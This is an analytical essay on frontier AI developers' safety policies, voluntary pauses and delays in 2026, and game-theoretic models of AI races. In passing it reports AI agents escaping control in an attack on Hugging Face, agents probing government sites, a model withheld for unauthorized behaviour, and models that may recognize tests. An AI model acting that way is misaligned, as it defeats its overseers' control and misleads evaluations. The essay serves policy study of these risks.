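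According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its Astra model was close to a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September the company was still applying the framework and directing readers to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the critical level, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It said Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards. In this one case, a company with an escape clause publicly raised its requirements after reaching a serious threshold.

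Google DeepMind has a similar policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind was among the companies that had retreated from promises to pause.

### Karnofsky's case against unattainable targets

In February 2025, Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic to rewrite its safety policy. The rewrite gave his employer a great deal of freedom, so his arguments deserve the same scrutiny as any company's. But he also helped carry out the old policy, and his main complaint is about its effect on the people who had to follow it.

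He thinks a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The old policy required Anthropic to make it hard for people to use jailbreaks to get help with chemical and biological weapons. This requirement was largely why researchers prioritized classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

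Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and make sure that companies reselling the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes they cooperated because the company had declared a goal and made an officer responsible for it, and that Anthropic would not otherwise have reached the same level of protection. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

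The FAR.AI tests support his claim that the work succeeded. But OpenAI's safeguards also held up, and OpenAI had its own safety framework by then, so the comparison can't show how much either company's policy contributed to its results.

The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required protecting the weights even from skilled employees with authorized access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic could probably have met without some of its most prominent new measures. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in security, but he worries that the company focused on a few impressive controls over the weights and neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

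He thinks the policy did harm through its levels above ASL-3. They seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, which in his view meant something close to a pause. The goals were too remote to organize work around. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements didn't apply soon.

The standard also put pressure on Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would set it back badly and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that protections were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

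A strict standard can therefore make a company less safe if it discourages people from finding out how dangerous the company's models are. This is a good argument against letting a company judge for itself whether it must stop, but a weaker one against requiring it to stop, because an independent judge with nothing to lose would not face the same pressure. Anthropic moved a little way toward such a judge by accepting outside reviews after it had dropped the requirement.

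Under the new policy, Anthropic sets its concrete safety goals in a public roadmap. It promises to try not to weaken goals simply because it missed them, but it no longer promises to stop development if it misses them. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometers, where he would get a better time by trying to beat his personal record than the world record.

Some evidence suggests that the roadmap has worked as he hoped. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them, and had moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, with an automated system that it compared with almost five months of bounties. But Anthropic chose the target and graded its own result. Reaching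 the target shows that the company can complete a difficult project, but not that the risk from its models is low, which the old standard was meant to establish.

### What the broken promise was worth

Critics reply that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic's promise changed little while the company could easily comply, and Anthropic dropped it once its leaders could foresee having to stop. In the meantime, its reputation for restraint may have helped it recruit staff and gain officials' trust.

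Karnofsky answers that Anthropic's commitment was never as strict as people think, because the company had always kept the right to revise its policy. He describes the promise to pause as "implied" and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of something stronger. But Anthropic had explicitly described its commitment to pause as the most notable part of a policy it was adopting unilaterally, so readers could reasonably expect it to pause alone.

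The timing supports both sides. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. In November, less than nine months later, it announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. The previous policy had a similar threshold, and by Karnofsky's account crossing it would have required a pause or slowdown. Critics can argue that Anthropic escaped its promise shortly before it would have taken effect. Karnofsky can reply that Anthropic admitted crossing the threshold because doing so no longer threatened the company, as he had predicted. Both may be right, in which case the old policy would have led to either a pause or a less honest assessment, and nobody can now find out which.

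He also denies that the company acted opportunistically. The revision took about a year, and he thinks that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse, because it would have taught other developers that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He doubts that any frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy. A company that had made the promise for appearances would have abandoned it and made all safety policies look foolish. If he is right, the February revision gave up less than critics thought, but they also have more reason to distrust the promises that remain.

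Some critics had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments. One was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for the lack of government regulation. METR had always said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. GovAI notes that such policies have since formed a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky has found it much easier to get lawmakers to require what companies already do. By that reasoning, a company that drops its promise to pause makes it a little harder to persuade a government to require pauses.

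The critics also object to what could happen when every company has an escape clause. Suppose that three developers score 90, 70 and 30 for protection, and that each may relax its standard as long as it stays above a less careful rival. The developers at 90 and 70 could both drop to 31. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rival prevents a further drop, but it ties their standards to those of the least careful company with a comparable system. OpenAI would also have to judge that its adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Like Glover's bandits, who each take one bean from every bowl, several companies could each honestly reach that conclusion about their own small contribution and together add a great deal of risk.

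Appendix A has a similar weakness, because one careless competitor can release Anthropic from the duty to match the careful ones. Karnofsky regards the appendix as a way to signal Anthropic's intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He wouldn't want Anthropic to promise a pause whenever it lacked proof that its competitors were behaving well, because Anthropic knows too little about its competitors and might have to make a very large sacrifice that nobody thought useful.

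Anthropic accepts that company policies can't solve this problem. It writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant frontier developers and decided which ones must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

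## What holding back shows, and what rivals did when it happened

A safety policy can require a developer to pause when it fails a standard, as Anthropic's did until February 2026. But a standard can be useful even if every company fails it and nobody pauses. If a developer tries to write a safety case for a new model and has to admit that its tests can't rule out sabotage, governments and the public learn that the people who understand the model best can't vouch for it. Researchers learn which step of the case failed and can work on it.

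A developer that only compares itself with its rivals reveals much less. If it reports that its model is half as dangerous as a competitor's, its model's risk could be 1% or 30%.

Karnofsky found that very distant targets did little to organize work inside Anthropic, but they can have more effect outside AI companies. For example, RAND called its top security level impossible in 2024, and two years later a task force was drafting requirements for it.

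### Publishing, delaying and stopping

A developer that fails a standard can publish the failure and continue, delay until it has done more work, or stop. The argument about ceding the frontier is strongest against stopping and has almost no force against publishing.

Publishing a failed safety case gives rivals no extra time. Someone can therefore accept all six premises of the argument and still insist that developers write safety cases and publish the ones that fail. METR's escape clause and Anthropic's comparative risk reports both rest on this idea. Publication may still hurt the company, because an admission of danger may frighten customers, help people who sue, or invite regulation. The main weakness of publication is that readers will notice when a company ignores its own warning, and they will stop reading the admissions if every new model comes with the same one.

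OpenAI came close to this course in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its coming model. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and strengthened the safeguards, but by 11 September it was selling the model, and customers were using it so heavily that the company was short of computing power.

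A developer that delays a model loses some of its lead but gains time to repair whatever failed. It would lose far more by stopping, which a company can do only once. It would then have no new frontier models to provide evidence about, and officials would have less reason to consult it.

### Why costly acts are more credible

In August 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed criticisms of the statement, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because a speaker can make it about as easily whether or not it is true.

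A delay can be better evidence. Let R be what a developer loses by delaying, B what it gains in reputation and influence, and D the value it places on avoiding the harm it fears. It will delay if R < B + D. A developer that sees no danger has a D of zero, so it will delay only if R < B. Observers can tell the two apart only when

B < R < B + D.

If the delay costs less than the goodwill is worth, both developers will delay. If it costs too much, neither will.

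How much officials can learn from a delay depends on how often companies delay without having found serious danger. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a company has found serious danger in its new model, and that 80% of companies in that position would delay. If 40% of companies that had found nothing would also delay, for the publicity, then news of a delay should raise the officials' estimate to 33%. If only 5% would, it should raise the estimate to 80%.

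Officials can't draw the opposite conclusion when a company carries on, because a company that cares little about harm to other people has a small D no matter how dangerous its model is.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive said in September that he expected a shift of focus toward safety to cost something, but thought it worthwhile because it would maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. That confidence is part of B, and the more a company gains from it, the less we can infer about the danger from the company's delay.

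### The grey zone

Karnofsky objects to a developer pausing alone because people may not believe its warning if it can't show either that the risk is low or that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

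If a company paused in that position, officials would ask for proof of danger and it would have none. Karnofsky expected in February 2026 that Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist, while its rivals would work with new energy and probably raise money and hire more easily. People might then disbelieve a better-founded warning later. He also argued that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, since nobody can suspect it of asking because it is losing.

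He can imagine circumstances in which a company could best raise the alarm by pausing on its own. But that would depend on the politics and evidence at the time, so he doesn't want a company to promise a pause in advance.

Some of this difficulty comes from the burden of proof. Nobody accuses a drug company of raising a false alarm when it withholds a medicine whose trials are unfinished, because regulators treat "not yet shown to be safe" as sufficient reason to wait. Karnofsky would like governments to adopt a similar rule for AI. Until they do, a developer that pauses has to persuade people who expect proof of danger. It can at least say accurately that it can't tell how dangerous its system is. Unlike a prediction that the system will kill people, that warning won't have been wrong if no disaster follows.

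### What would end the grey zone

A trial can leave the question open even when the model makes a large difference. Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory task with an AI model's help and another 100 attempt it without. If 20 succeed with the model and 10 without, the model appears to double the success rate. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points, so people could disagree about whether the result is alarming or just noise.

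Evidence of safety accumulates slowly too. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so researchers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a million uses. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange if the model can recognize a test.

The strongest evidence of danger, short of a disaster, would be a serious failure under ordinary working conditions that outside evaluators could reproduce. The strongest evidence of safety would be a safety case that capable outsiders had tried and failed to break, preferably one based on an understanding of how the model works as well as on its behavior. It would help if developers, officials and critics agreed beforehand which results would count, because otherwise each side can raise its demands after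 seeing the results.

The incidents of 2026 settled part of the dispute. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, nobody could reasonably deny that a leading company might lose control of its agents. But the damage was small, so people can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Karnofsky made his prediction five months before the attack, and the companies that held back afterward had an audience that was easier to persuade than the one he described.

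### Seven cases

The table describes seven cases in which a frontier developer held something back.

| Developer and period | What it held back | How long | Stated reason | What rivals did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | The full GPT-2 model | 9 months | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Some withheld copies; others published them | OpenAI published the model |
| Google, 2021–23 | Public use of its chatbot LaMDA | About 22 months | Errors, bias and damage to its reputation | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Google hurried out its own chatbot |
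| Anthropic, 2022–23 | The first Claude | Nearly a year | Safety research; fear of speeding up the field | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Anthropic released Claude |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | General use of Claude Mythos Preview | About 2 months | Its hacking ability | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro | Selected organizations used the model for defense |
| OpenAI, August–October 2026 | Some training of its most advanced models | 2 weeks, then 6 to 11 days | Weak security around its own models | Anthropic continued, then delayed in November | OpenAI tightened its security |
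| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a later version came out in November | Unauthorized behavior | Anthropic released new models | OpenAI skipped a version |
| Anthropic, November 2026–January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment | OpenAI's leaders published proposals | Anthropic moved staff to safety work |

In five of the cases, the developer held back a release but could keep training. Holding back a release may lose a developer customers, but it need not slow its technical progress. Only OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's pretraining delay directly slowed work on the next generation of models.

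### GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it at first published only a much smaller version, then released larger ones in stages. It used the delay to study how people might misuse the model. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from several versions, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the next largest. OpenAI published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

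Not all rivals had waited. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two recent graduates of Brown University disagreed with holding back and published their version in August, which took about $50,000 worth of computing. Their release alone was enough to make a comparable model public.

Critics called the staged release of GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and it became a standard example of crying wolf. The absence of visible harm is consistent with that criticism, but also with OpenAI's view that a gradual release let people prepare. The next year, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through its own servers, which gave it both revenue and more control over misuse.

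Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and kept it from the public, apart from limited trials that began in August 2022. Its executives worried that a chatbot would make false or offensive statements under Google's name. Google also had a commercial reason to hold back, because a chatbot might damage its profitable search business. Two of the engineers behind its chatbot work left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022.

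OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to recalibrate the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and opened it to users in March. This episode is the closest match in the record to the prediction that holding back cedes the frontier. Google waited, lost the lead in a new market, and then became less cautious. But it kept its place at the frontier because it had continued to train models.

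Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. In March 2023, the company wrote that it hadn't wanted to speed up the field, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to lead the market that ChatGPT created.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did little to reassure its rivals. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's leaders rushed out ChatGPT partly because they feared that competitors would release chatbots first. Anthropic had not announced its decision publicly. Rivals can't respond to restraint they don't know about, and they may respond instead to the model they imagine a competitor has.

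### The delays of 2026

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's reason for caution was more than marketing, since Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

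OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro that same April, but Anthropic's restriction still gave the organizations with access about two months to repair their software before Anthropic sold a similar model to everyone. A developer that holds back can therefore give defenders useful time even if no rival slows down.

OpenAI's first training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported on 19 August that the company had stopped training its latest models for two weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

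In September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again after another security incident. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story. The story dates the decision to 25 September, six days before training resumed on 1 October, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

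OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own AI agents attack the restricted environments in which it trains models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and that OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet. The pause also helped people who don't use OpenAI's models, because the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its developers have since released corrected versions.

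Nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that it had met its own condition for resuming. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

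Altman had wanted rivals to slow down too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a September staff meeting he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and METR found that Anthropic's work on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic slowed down while OpenAI's training was paused, the effect wasn't visible from outside.

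Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had already postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from capabilities work to safety projects. Customers could still use all of Anthropic's current models.

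Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait for new models that advance the frontier before it uses them in research on more capable successors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers this a small first step toward a speed limit on self-improving AI.

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would follow. The same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people, and they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. By 5 December, rivals had had less than a week to react to the announcement of Anthropic's delay, so their silence about delays of their own proves little.

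### Whether the delays were convenient

Skeptics mainly object that these delays were too short to matter and that the companies chose moments when waiting did them little harm or was useful. In terms of the inequality above, they think R was smaller than B.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leads are so short, but the delay looks small relative to the speed of the field. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it was a year ago, it could stop entirely for six weeks and still advance about 1.8 times as far in twelve months as it did at the old rate, and in fact only pretraining stopped. Six weeks is enough to fix known security weaknesses, but probably too short for the scientific advances that a safety case for superintelligence would require.

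A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic would have given up almost nothing by pausing. The transfer of staff is some evidence against this. A gap between pretraining runs might leave the pretraining team with less to do, but some of those who moved had worked on reinforcement learning or on running finished models for customers, and the gap would not have reduced those teams' work.

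Another commenter expected an employee to expose a fake pause. A third thought Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for such a minor gain, at least until it was within months of superintelligence. On that view, outsiders can trust the company's signals now but should trust them less as superintelligence gets closer. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could settle whether a pause was real by checking how the company used its chips, if it let them publish their findings.

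The delay also suits Anthropic's political aims. One skeptic pointed out that it ends at about the time the new US Congress takes its seats. Amodei doesn't hide the connection. In his essay, he proposes federal legislation and describes Anthropic's own measures as demonstrating that it believes in those proposals. A company can sincerely want a law and also benefit from looking responsible while legislators write it.

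Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. It had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News. They may have risen for other reasons, and one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. Still, waiting did not obviously do the company much harm.

A slowdown suited OpenAI's own interests. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause in September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, and it could use chips freed from training to serve customers. It also confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. But The Wall Street Journal broke that story, and OpenAI had publicly paused its training for embarrassing reasons. If OpenAI had wanted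 only publicity, it would probably have chosen a more flattering occasion.

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that its security had failed, which it had largely admitted, but weaker evidence that it would wait without an incident. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that it was willing to wait before an incident occurred. Nobody yet knows how much of its lead Anthropic was willing to give up, partly because OpenAI had already lost some time. OpenAI's two pauses totaled three to four weeks, not counting its largest run, so Anthropic's net loss against its closest rival may be only two or three weeks.

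### How much seven cases can show

That last calculation suggests one way restraint might spread. When a company slows down, its rivals lose less by slowing down too. OpenAI's pauses may have made it easier for Anthropic to delay in November, which would be a small example of what Glover called a spiral. But both companies were also responding to the same incidents, public alarm and prospect of new laws, so Anthropic might have delayed even if OpenAI had never paused.

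Separating these explanations would require knowing what Anthropic would have done that autumn if OpenAI had kept training. No comparison group can show this, because there are only a few frontier developers and each watches the others. The older cases have the same problem. Google might have released a chatbot in early 2023 even if ChatGPT had not existed, though the speed of its reaction makes that doubtful.

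The seven cases are also not all independent, because ChatGPT ended both Google's caution and Anthropic's, and the last three cases happened within a few months of one another. Cases in which a developer waited and never mentioned it are missing. If rivals tend to react differently to public delays than to private ones, the known cases give a distorted picture.

Even if none of seven independent delays had led a rival to delay as well, the true chance of such a response could still be as high as 35% (the 95% upper limit). If the cases represent only four independent episodes, the limit rises to 53%. We therefore can't tell from the record whether q, the extra chance of a general halt when one careful developer stops, is above the 20% break-even in the first worked case or below the 0.6% break-even in the third. A general halt would also require much more than one rival delaying for a few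 weeks.

The cases are better evidence for narrower claims. A company can briefly hold something back and remain at the frontier, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did. A delay can also have benefits that don't depend on rivals, such as repaired software or better security. GPT-2 and ChatGPT show that one developer can't keep a capability from the world by withholding it when others are able and willing to release something similar.

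None of the seven developers' decisions was a permanent stop, and none put the developer's survival at risk. If Anthropic is dissatisfied in January and extends its delay while OpenAI continues to train, each further week will hurt Anthropic more than each of the first six did. Rivals, officials and investors would then have stronger evidence of what Anthropic believes about the danger, and Anthropic would find out whether any of them would act on that evidence.

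## Agreements among developers to slow down together

A careful developer could offer to stop building if its rivals do. This option is missing from the argument about ceding the frontier, in which the developer either keeps building or stops alone. Whether the rivals would accept the offer depends on what they want and what they believe about the danger.

### Three games

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100. If both pause or both race, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, so each developer's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of no catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

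In the first case, there is no risk if both pause, a 20% risk if one races and a 30% risk if both do.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| **A races** | 64, 16 | 35, 35 |

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (64 instead of 50) or races (35 instead of 16), and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 35 each, although they would get 50 each if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't change this unless somebody punishes the developer that breaks it.

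Now suppose that the risk is 50% if one races and 60% if both do.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. A now does best by pausing if B pauses and racing if B races. If A thinks B will pause with probability x, A's expected payoff is 10 + 40x from pausing and 20 + 20x from racing, so pausing is better when x is above 50%. Neither developer gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping, so they need confidence in each other more than they need penalties.

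Only the risk differs between the two tables, so greater danger can make cooperation easier. The size of the prize also affects whether developers cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of a race underestimate the danger and overestimate what the winner would gain. Both mistakes would make an assurance game look like a prisoner's dilemma.

Karnofsky doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the AI industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Suppose A expects the high risks shown in the second table, while B thinks there is no risk.

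| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| **A races** | 40, 20 | 20, 50 |

B will race whatever A does. It also gains nothing from an agreement, because it expects 50 whether both pause or both race. A can foresee this, so it races too. To change the outcome, somebody would have to compel B to pause or convince it of the danger.

A rival that would exploit a pause might still sign an agreement. If B accepted the lower risk estimates in the first table, it would race while A paused, but it would prefer a binding pause for both (50) to a race (35). Karnofsky's observation is therefore a stronger objection to pausing alone than to an enforceable agreement.

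Public statements don't reveal which game the companies are playing. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer as "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, since developers in either would rather all pause than all race. Even in an assurance game, a developer that secretly meant to race would have every reason to say the same things as a sincere one, because it would get 40 instead of 20 if its rival paused.

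### A race model from 2013

The tables include only two choices, but real developers can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how many precautions to take.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The enmity e ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than taking fewer precautions does.

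Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε becomes ε/µ likelier to win, and winning is worth se more to it than letting the other team win. Its gain is therefore εse/µ. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now ε likelier, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

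s = µ/(2e).

With n teams, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If there are two teams and µ and e are both 1, each chooses 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster.

A team that knows its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. In the two-team example, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the risk is 67%.

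If every team has full information, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s, its chance of avoiding disaster. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ to overtake the leader. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the fraction of a safe outcome's value that it loses by not winning. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), so the leader can deter the runner-up only by keeping its own safety level at or below Δ/e. When e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster.

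The table gives the chance of disaster for several combinations, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, which is a reason for teams to share discoveries or merge. More teams usually make it more dangerous. But they can make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. For example, with the importance of skill (µ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

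Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. In their model, ignorance is never less safe than knowledge and is often much safer. This seems to count against any agreement that requires developers to show one another what they are doing.

In the model, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and µ and e are 1, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 50%, because the remaining teams have less reason to cut corners. People who worry about ceding the frontier expect the opposite, but they assume that the developer who leaves is more careful than the others, whereas all the teams in the model have the same values and choose their safety levels in the same way.

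A team might do even more good by staying in the race and committing to be careful. Suppose one of two teams, in the same state of ignorance, publicly commits to complete safety. The other team can then win more easily, so it does best by raising its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. That team wins two thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The committed team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33. This result requires the rival to believe the commitment and to fear a disaster as much as the committed team does, and Karnofsky's opportunistic rival would do neither.

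### What newer models add

More recent work also finds that extra competitors make a race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three equally capable companies, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, that progress takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they all follow the common rule that maximizes their joint profit, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. The risk from racing is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. These figures depend on illustrative inputs, and Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario.

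The model shows why companies race so much faster than they would choose to together. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's chance of winning the main commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, a monthly r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month. Companies acting together would accept a delay that cut the hazard by only 0.25%, because one of them will win the prize either way and together they bear the whole hazard.

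If one company adopts the common rule's pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on this research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. Restraint by one company therefore helps somewhat in Gan's model, but all the companies in the model are equally dangerous to begin with, so this restraint couldn't do the harm that the argument about ceding the frontier predicts.

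Models differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it doesn't, because the catastrophe would hurt both sides and so cancels out when each compares its options. Each side then acts on its fear of being overtaken. That makes sense if each side expects the other to build the system whatever happens, which is the replacement premise again.

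The conclusion changes if companies can watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's full-speed work raises its own profit, β the rate at which its rival's work lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Two thresholds for the disaster rate determine what the firms do:

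(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Suppose that full-speed work raises a firm's own profit by about 20% a year and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. The thresholds for the disaster rate under racing are then 5% and 10% a year. Below 5%, the firms race, because they value the extra growth more than the added safety. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 10%, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

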